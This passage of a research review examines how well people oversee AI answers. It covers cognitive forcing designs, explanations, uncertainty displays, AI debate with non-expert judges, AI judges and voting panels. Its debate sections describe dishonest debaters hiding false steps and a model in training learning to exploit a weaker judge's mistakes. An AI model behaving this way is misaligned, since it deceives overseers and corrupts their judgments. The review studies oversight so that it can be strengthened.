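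Cognitive forcing helped both the half of participants who enjoy thinking more and the half who enjoy it less to pick the right ingredient. On the complete decision, only the first half improved significantly, moving ahead of the other half after the two had been level without forcing. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy thinking. This is plausible, but they tested each half separately, and a significant gain in one half doesn't show that it exceeds the gain in the other. The two gains differ by about 6 percentage points, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 4 points for that difference, so it could be due to chance.

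The gap could widen because a forcing design gives people a chance to think but cannot make them take it. During a 30-second wait, one overseer might work out an answer while another looks at their phone. Suppose the design raises the share of errors the first overseer catches from 40% to 60% and leaves the second at 20%. The average rises from 30% to 40%, which looks like success, but the second overseer still misses four in five errors. Employers should therefore check the results of the weakest overseers as well as the average.

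### Forcing designs for language models

More recent experiments have adapted these ideas to language models, with mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest got no prompt.

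People prompted to look for assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and people prompted to consider "what if" questions missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. The design of the prompt therefore seems to matter, and a poorly designed prompt may not help people catch more errors than they would without one.

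A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusted for the task and for personal traits, appears to contradict this. In it, the odds of an accurate judgment were less than half as high for people who looked for assumptions as for people with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). But this analysis also reverses the order of all four groups, and it makes the tasks with errors look easier than the others, although people did worse on them. Most likely, it predicted mistakes instead of accurate judgments. If so, looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of a mistake. As published, the results are weak evidence on whether looking for assumptions helps or hurts.

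In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer difficult questions from the American law school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Everyone answered before seeing any advice, so the experiment tested what other designs add to answering first. Participants then saw ordinary advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or an argument that did not name the answer.

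On the law questions, highlighting words and withholding the answer made people better at rejecting wrong advice. People also seemed to use correct advice less, but that drop was not significant. Only the reminder improved the balance between following correct advice and following wrong advice on these questions, and it did not improve it on the jar task. No design significantly improved accuracy on either task. People got 36% of the law questions right alone and 46% with advice. They would have got 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever they or the AI had it.

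The reminder's success is surprising, given that general warnings did not detectably weaken the illusory truth effect. Its effect may also fade, because people can learn to ignore a warning that appears every time, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. Each participant in their experiment saw only four pieces of advice.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations are meant to help people check an AI's answer, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Sources let people check the answer elsewhere. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in an experiment where 308 people each answered eight two-option questions with help from an AI. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither. The last two columns show discernment and caution, calculated here from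 the published averages.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discernment (d') | Caution (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

When the AI gave only its answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They wrote 32 from two books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. One question was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. Most of the trial group wrongly said yes, forgetting or not knowing that echidnas lay eggs too. Most people already believe the wrong answer to such questions, so many of those who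 agreed with the AI's wrong answers would have given them without the AI.

Comparisons between designs are still fair, because the researchers randomly assigned designs to questions. Explanations mainly made people less cautious, so they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but helped less when there was also an explanation.

Sources probably helped some people much more than others, since 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links. Part of this difference may arise because careful people are more likely to click. Even people who clicked were usually wrong in these cases, although the links were real and mostly accurate. The citations AI systems give in practice are often worse, and the dermatology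 doctors described earlier did not reliably notice when a cited passage did not support the AI's answer.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers and 83% of the consistent wrong ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces should highlight contradictions. The idea is promising, but people may have agreed less often because those three questions were easier. Software that highlights contradictions would also miss false explanations that are consistent.

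### When explanations help most

Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people, 20 for each design, answered ten questions from the law school admission test with advice from ChatGPT, which was right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
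|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations improved both columns, so they did more than change how often people accepted its answers. This was the only design with which people beat the AI's own 60% accuracy. People still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors, though in some of those cases they rejected its answer and then chose another wrong one.

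Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing part of a pattern. Among 100 people, those who saw written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any design, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences between designs were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and the advice came from two different AI systems, so some errors may have been easier to catch. In another experiment, 27 people saw the AI's answer to such puzzles first and its explanation afterwards. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49%.

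A law question contains everything needed to judge an argument about it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. A written description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture, and a reader can't check an unfamiliar fact about mammals by reading more from the same AI. This difference would explain why the same kind of help worked in one setting and failed in the others, although no experiment here varied how easy the explanation was to check.

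The length of an AI answer may also affect whether people notice its errors. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to reasoning questions, seven of them with planted errors. Participants caught an estimated 54% of errors in medium-length answers, compared with 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. Short answers may give people too little to check, while the extra text in long ones may make errors harder to find.

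This is weak evidence for any ideal length. The 95% confidence intervals for medium answers (36% to 71%) and long ones (17% to 49%) overlap. There were only two or three wrong answers at each of the three lengths, seven in total, so one obvious error could have produced the pattern. The longest answer was only 150 words, much shorter than many chatbot answers. A more informative result is that people missed most of the errors in short and long answers, even though they could have caught each one by comparing the conclusion with the reasoning, since Friedman and colleagues had changed only the conclusion.

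### Showing the AI's uncertainty

An uncertainty display is meant to draw attention to the answers, or parts of answers, that are most likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three such displays on 192 people who did not work in medicine. They answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four. One display showed an uncertainty score for the whole answer, one showed a score for each step of the argument, and one shaded uncertain words in red.

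| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the AI more overall. Scores for each step led people to open links on fewer questions (32%, compared with 56% without a display) and to search the web less. They may have felt that the answers had already been checked.

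These displays could only have worked if the AI's confidence scores were lower for its wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used realistic scores, which are often too high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which language models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Newer models may do better, but a display that shows nearly the same number beside every answer doesn't help people spot the wrong ones. Shading based on scores for single words can also mark the wrong thing, because a model can split its probability between two words with the same meaning while giving a high probability to a false claim.

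Reliable expressions of uncertainty seem to help. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which they improved people's accuracy. Wording may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

Developers can also use the AI's uncertainty to decide which questions a person should answer. In the visual puzzle study, people who saw the AI's probabilities got 60.5% right. Cohen and colleagues later calculated from the same data that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the study had used the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and the person's answer otherwise. A new test might show a smaller gain, but the difference suggests that people made poor use of the probabilities they saw.

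### Adapting help to the person

Adaptive assistance gives different help to people who rely on the AI too much. Swaroop and colleagues tested it on 526 people in a second logic-puzzle experiment, using the two-question test described earlier to classify each person as overreliant or not.

The version for overreliant people showed the AI's advice only when the AI was certain. The version for everyone else always showed the advice, usually before people answered. The table gives people's accuracy in percentage points above or below the AI's, which was about 70%.

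| How the advice appeared | Overreliant people | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Version meant for them | +3 | +5 |
| Version meant for the other group | −3 | +8 |
| Always before answering | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix of designs | −10 | +9 |

Adaptation significantly helped overreliant people. The gap between them and the others was 12 points when the advice always came first, and 2 points with adaptation. The gap narrowed partly because the others scored lower, though that drop could be chance. Across everyone, adaptation brought no significant gain, and it slowed the others from about 44 to 51 seconds per question.

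The results in the table suggest that a simpler design would be to give everyone the version meant for overreliant people. People who were not overreliant scored 8 points above the AI with that version. Giving it to everyone would therefore have produced an average of about 6 points above the AI, compared with 4 for the adaptive design, with no need to classify anybody.

However, both designs depend on an unrealistic simulated AI. Swaroop and colleagues made it uncertain whenever its advice was wrong and certain otherwise, so hiding uncertain advice removed every wrong answer and left only correct and second-best ones. A real chatbot is often confident when it is wrong, so hiding only its uncertain advice would still show those errors to the people least likely to notice them.

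The experiment gives another reason to classify people by what they do instead of by questionnaire. The link between overreliance and low need for cognition was significant in the first experiment but not in this larger one (p = 0.13). Overreliant people did score lower on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider opinions that differ from one's own. This result is promising but comes from a single experiment.

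### Time, dislike and rejected correct answers

Checking takes time. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they ignored the sources. A 30-second wait before each of 200 answers would add 100 minutes to an overseer's day, and that time would be wasted if the overseer didn't use it to think.

People also tend to dislike the designs that protect them. In the meal experiment, people handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The drop in liking came from the half of participants with a high need for cognition, whose average rating fell from 3.75 to 3.44 out of 5. The other half's ratings did not change significantly. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that professionals in medicine or law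 may tolerate designs that demand effort, whereas consumers usually abandon them. An employer can require staff to use an unpopular design, but staff who resent it may click through it without thinking.

The cost in rejected correct answers depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let w be the share of its answers that are wrong, G the gain in people's accuracy on those, and L the loss on the rest. Then:

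change in overall accuracy = wG − (1 − w)L

In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong (G) and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right (L), so it raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (5/24). If people reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if avoiding a mistake when the AI is wrong mattered at least five times as much as avoiding one when it is right. That may be true for a dangerous drug dose but is unlikely for a film recommendation.

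### Which design for which overseer?

Answering before seeing the AI's answer suits experts on tasks short enough to do twice, such as reading a scan. The experts can compare their own answer with the AI's, and their employer gets a record of who changed a right answer to a wrong one. This is impractical for a 20-page draft, where it is worth testing questions about the draft's assumptions instead.

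Explanations are most useful when the overseer has the evidence at hand, as with a contract, a calculation or a piece of code. For factual claims, sources are better, but the interface should show the supporting passage next to the claim, because most people will not open a link. The interface could also require overseers to mark the words that support a claim before approving it. This would reach people who never open links, though the experiments described here did not test it.

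Changing which answers reach people who accept nearly everything, or who work in a hurry, is probably better than asking them to think harder. If the AI's uncertainty reliably predicts its errors, the software can send the answers it is uncertain about to a stronger overseer. If it doesn't, an uncertainty display may do more harm than good, and the employer should leave it out. Whatever the design, a trial that mixes planted errors with correct answers should report results separately for the people who caught the fewest errors in an earlier test.

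None of this helps much when overseers can neither answer the question themselves nor check the AI's explanation. Debate, in which a second AI argues against the first, is meant to help them find the flaw.

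## Can non-experts judge AI arguments and debates?

Non-experts can judge AI debates with some success. In two studies, people became more accurate after two AI systems argued for opposing answers, but not after one AI argued alone. Even after a debate, they were wrong 30% of the time in one study and 42% in the other. AI judges often score higher, but mainly on questions whose answers they may already know.

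### Why the judge is often a non-expert

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes three levels of difficulty in supervising an AI. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They can't demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can recognize a good one. On the hardest tasks they can't recognize a good result either, because the flaw in an answer may be too subtle for them. Even a leading specialist is then in much the same position as a non-expert. Experts are also scarce and expensive, so a developer who needs many thousands of judgments may have to use non-experts even for questions that some expert could settle.

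Researchers imitate this situation with questions whose answers are already known, so that they can score the judges. They pair people who don't know the answer with a model that may be able to give it. In many experiments, the AI can read a story that the judge can't see. Others use questions on specialist subjects, or have a weaker AI judge a stronger one.

### How consultancy and debate work

In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and responds to a judge's questions for a fixed number of rounds, and then the judge chooses an answer. Researchers usually assign the AI's answer so that it is right half the time, which means a judge who always believes the AI does no better than chance. In a variant called open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

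In the debate method that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AIs each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In their example, one AI recommends a vacation in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first raises a problem the judge need not have thought of, that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

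Debate can also reduce a large task to one small check. Suppose an AI overstates the number of primes below a million by one. No judge could test every number. But the AI must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to the false total, at least one of them is false too, and the opponent points to it. The AI then has to split that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 rounds, the AI and its opponent disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

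In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who reads one AI's answer can check solutions to problems in a class called NP. If two AIs debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much larger.

The proposal assumes that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a question to be settled by experiment, and there are several reasons to doubt it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a compelling lie can defeat the correct answer with the help of a misleading argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides the false step so well that the opponent can only guess where it is. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge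 the error. Judges also make mistakes, but formal proofs about debate treat the human's judgments as correct by definition, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

The choice of judge may therefore matter a lot. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggest that debate amplifies a judge's existing abilities and biases. It helps a judge who can follow an argument and check facts to find the right facts, but a judge with strong biases may welcome misleading evidence and ignore the rebuttal, which skilled debaters would learn to exploit. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability. They call this an intuition, and nobody has measured where such a threshold might be.

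Experiments from 2022 to 2024 had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that in 2022, debates of one or two turns about a story did not significantly improve people's accuracy. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the 2023 paper's longer debates between humans did help, but debates between GPT-4 models did not. In 2024, stronger AI debaters helped non-experts reach up to 88% accuracy on questions about a story they couldn't read, as Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the text, so some of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting passages that judges couldn't otherwise read.

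### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, two of them on group discussion, with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Participants chose a statement, went through three rounds of argument from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The experiments used no hidden text, and participants were not allowed to look anything up.

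Among the 92 people who read a debate about their question, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But consultancy raised people's confidence more (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than debate did (from 58 to 68).

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Its final score is also not clearly above 50%, since with 92 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%. The 9-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance.

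The false side also had a handicap, because Carro and colleagues required each AI to argue in line with a general position on the topic. The AI defending the false statement about the 1970s also had to maintain that nobody had built reliable supersonic aircraft, and its opponent only had to mention Concorde. An AI that could choose its own falsehood would probably choose one harder to refute. A consultant defending the false statement had the same handicap but no opponent to bring up Concorde, which may explain part of the difference between the two set-ups.

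Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether they learned anything they could use on other questions.

People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled everyone who had read a debate about their own question, including those who later joined a discussion. These participants were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore give less weight to hesitant verdicts, though about a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

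### Debates about claims people already have views on

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views on it and 34 skeptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued from sources the researchers gave it, and judges could question it between rounds. Each set-up produced 448 sessions.

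| Judges | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Skeptical views | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and skeptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate, but the groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to the two set-ups (p = 0.13). Mainstream views gave judges little advantage even at the start. For example, someone who believes that masks work may reject a true claim that some masks work badly.

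We can use the published figures from both studies to calculate H, the share of wrong first answers that judges corrected, and F, the share of right first answers that they abandoned. The last two columns use H and F.

| Set-up | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Discernment (d') | Caution (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% | −0.07 | 0.19 |
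| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy because they abandoned far fewer right answers. They did not correct more of their mistakes. This makes sense, since nobody defends a right answer when a lone consultant attacks it, whereas in a debate the other AI does. If debate had merely given stubborn people more reasons to keep their first answer, they should also have corrected far fewer wrong ones, but the correction rate was only 6 points lower after debate in the first study and 1 point lower in the second. The exact figures are uncertain, because each percentage in the first study is based on only about 40 to 50 people, and the second study had the same 68 people judge many claims.

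### When judges know what the model thinks

Both studies compared debate with a weak alternative. Their consultant was wrong half the time, which made it much less useful than the chatbots people actually consult. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder comparison, with a model that was right on three questions out of four and judges who knew it was usually right. In the paper's first study, 192 people answered two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate.

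People's accuracy improved from 55% to 71%, but the model alone got 75%. Those who read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, and their gains did not differ significantly. When the model's guess was wrong, however, those who read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). If the arguments made no difference when the model was right, the 4-point gap must come entirely from the quarter of questions it got wrong, which implies an advantage of about 16 points on those. That would be valuable in an overseer, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned to analyze those questions separately, so another experiment needs to confirm the result.

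Reading both arguments also made people less inclined to follow the model in general. The odds they gave to its answer rose about threefold during the conversation, compared with fivefold for people who had not read the arguments. The arguments did not significantly widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and towards wrong ones. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from general caution rather than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

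People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's guess was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to find out how. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer by itself. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or did both. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that tells a consistent false story.

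In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half of them also received a list of research questions the model had written to help people check its answer. The lists did not help, as people who got them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

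Researching the model's answer also made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who confirms three true details in a wrong answer may come to trust its conclusion. A bonus of $15 for each right answer did not prevent this rise in confidence.

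The same problem could affect debates outside the laboratory. If judges know or can guess which side the model under review would take, they may favor that side before the debate starts. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy. The debate experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues did not make that comparison, because both assigned the consultant its answer.

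### Which people judge best?

There is almost no evidence on which traits make someone a good judge of AI arguments. Of these three projects, only Recchia and colleagues' reports a test of cognitive reflection, which was not significantly related to accuracy in their first study (p = 0.37). People who were better with numbers were somewhat more accurate (correlation 0.25), but the link disappeared in analyses that adjusted for other factors. None of the three reports a result for need for cognition or trust in AI. Carro and colleagues recorded judges' beliefs and confidence, and Rahman and colleagues' main analyses adjust for politics, place of residence and experience with language models.

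The null result for reflection is weak evidence that reflection is unrelated to being misled. Overall accuracy mostly depended on the three questions that the model got right, and each person saw only one that it got wrong. People were misled on that question about 62% of the time. If their true chances of being misled had a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability of this one-question test would be 0.17 by the formula given earlier. A true correlation of 0.30 with reflection would then show up as about 0.12, too small to be statistically significant with 192 people.

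The second study offers weak evidence that people differ in how well they judge, and that seeing an AI's answer hides the difference. Ten people did the same research without an AI answer and averaged 73%, like everyone else. But their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 for people who saw the AI's answer. With 48 questions, luck alone would produce about 6 points. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answer. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the pattern is consistent with the model's answer pulling both strong and weak judges towards the model's own accuracy.

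### What carries over from advice experiments

Consultancy closely resembles the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which an AI advisor argued for an assigned answer. When judges in Rahman and colleagues' consultancies disagreed with the consultant, they switched to its answer 75% of the time if it was right and 51% if it was wrong. In the advice experiments, these rates were 81% and 71%. Other findings from the advice experiments probably apply to consultancy too. People who trust AI would then follow the consultant more, those who enjoy thinking hard would resist slightly more, and those who are unsure of their own answer would be easy to mislead.

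Debate changes the judge's task, so the same traits may matter less or in different ways. Someone who trusts AI cannot just follow it when two AIs disagree. Being cautious does not help either, because rejecting one answer means accepting the other. The opposing AI also raises objections that judges would otherwise have to think of themselves, which could help less reflective judges most. But judges have to read and compare two arguments. People with a low need for cognition, who dislike effortful thought, may skim both and pick the side they already agreed with. If so, need for cognition would matter more in a debate than in a consultancy.

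Comparing two answers is also easier in principle than judging one. In signal detection theory, someone who judges answers one at a time, half of them wrong, can be right at most Φ(d'/2) of the time, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Someone who compares a right answer with a wrong one can be right up to Φ(d'/√2) of the time. For the d' of 0.62 found earlier among people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot, these limits are 62% and 67%. Debate could therefore add about 5 percentage points even if nobody became better at spotting errors. This assumes that the judge forms a separate impression of each answer, and that the wrong answer doesn't become more convincing when its defender can reply to objections.

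### Could AI judges replace people?

AI judges are cheap and don't get tired, and in some experiments they are more accurate than people. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same kind of debates as their human judges. With no special instructions, it got 69.8% right, about the same as people (70.1%). When the researchers told it to play a person with a given background and set of beliefs about COVID-19, and told the debaters about that person, it got 78.5% right.

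That result only weakly supports replacing people. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so the experiment did not test whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI. The facts about COVID-19 may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. It is unclear why role-playing someone with fixed beliefs, including mistaken ones, should improve accuracy by nearly 9 points.

Carro and colleagues asked AI judges for their answers before the debate, which shows how much the judges already knew. The table gives results for judges with no assigned beliefs.

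| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small open model) | 72% | 48% |
| People | 41% | 58% |

The larger models easily outscored people, but they did so even before reading the debate. Among the AI judges in the table, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2's score, and it made Gemma's significantly worse. The high scores therefore mostly reflect what the models already knew, and are weak evidence of how well they would judge an argument on a question they couldn't answer.

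Carro and colleagues created judges with mistaken views by instructing models to hold a false general belief about the topic. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Among people who really held such beliefs, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. The comparison is imperfect because a model that keeps its assigned belief may just be following instructions.

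Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions under which a critic helps a weaker AI judge. In their experiments, one AI solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, another could criticize the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which is harder to beat than the baseline in the human debate studies. The critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions with little effort before relying on an AI judge.

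The danger is greater when developers use the judge's verdicts to train the AI it is judging. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker Gemini judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside the model kept the judge accurate for much longer and slightly raised the model's best accuracy, from 72.6% to 74.7%.

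However, in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave the critic less room to explain a complicated flaw.

If an AI judge never changes, a model in training has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. AI judges are therefore safest where they can test an answer directly, for example by running code, and where people regularly check samples of the approved answers. On questions that neither the AI judge nor its human checkers can test, replacing the human judge doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide whether the AI judge is right.

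## Can a panel make up for the weaknesses of its members?

A panel can correct mistakes that its members make separately, but not mistakes that most of them share. Convincing falsehoods tend to mislead many people, so adding judges may help little. In the main experiment on AI debates, votes by groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, only about 4 percentage points more often than individuals.

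### How a majority vote changes accuracy

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, choose between two answers. Each has the same chance p of being right, and their mistakes are independent. Then:

chance that the majority is right = the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) for every k above n/2

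If five judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. Exactly three are right in 34.6% of cases, four in 25.9% and all five in 7.8%. With 25 such judges, the majority is right 85% of the time.

But when judges are usually wrong, voting makes them less accurate. If five judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right 32% of the time. With 25 such judges, it is right only 15% of the time.

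Judges who are good overall can still get certain questions wrong most of the time. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on 90% of questions, but only 30% of the time on the other 10%, where the false answer is especially convincing. A majority vote of five judges raises overall accuracy from 75% to 86%, but lowers accuracy on the deceptive questions from 30% to 16%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the drop.

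Some real falsehoods are convincing enough for this to happen. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, for example, the consistently wrong advisor persuaded 61% of students. If five students from that experiment had voted independently, the majority would have sided with the advisor about 70% of the time.

### How many approvals to require

When overseers approve or reject a single answer, the employer can require more than a simple majority. Overseer A, from the earlier example, approves 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. The table shows what a panel of five independent overseers like A would approve under different voting rules. The last column assumes that 20% of the AI's answers are wrong.

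| Rule | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Three of five must approve | 99% | 68% | 15% |
| Four of five must approve | 92% | 34% | 8% |
| All five must approve | 59% | 8% | 3% |

A five-person panel that decides by simple majority accepts more wrong answers than a single overseer does. Requiring four approvals cuts the share of wrong answers accepted from 60% to 34%, and the panel still accepts slightly more correct answers than one overseer would. The stricter rule catches errors by using the extra information that five people provide.

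The rule works less well against more convincing errors. If each overseer approved 80% of wrong answers, the four-of-five rule would let through 74% of them. In a debate, rejecting one answer means accepting the other, so a stricter rule would have to leave close votes undecided and send those questions to someone better qualified.

### When judges make the same mistakes

All of these figures assume independent mistakes. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then:

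effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the judges' mistakes are unrelated (r = 0), every judge counts fully, but if they always make the same mistakes (r = 1), the whole panel counts as one judge. Seven judges with an r of 0.3 count as only 2.5 independent judges, and no panel with that correlation can count as more than 3.3, however large it is.

Extra judges require just as much work even when they add little. With an r of 0.3, expanding a panel from three people to seven more than doubles the work but raises the effective number of judges only from 1.9 to 2.5. People's time is already scarce. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

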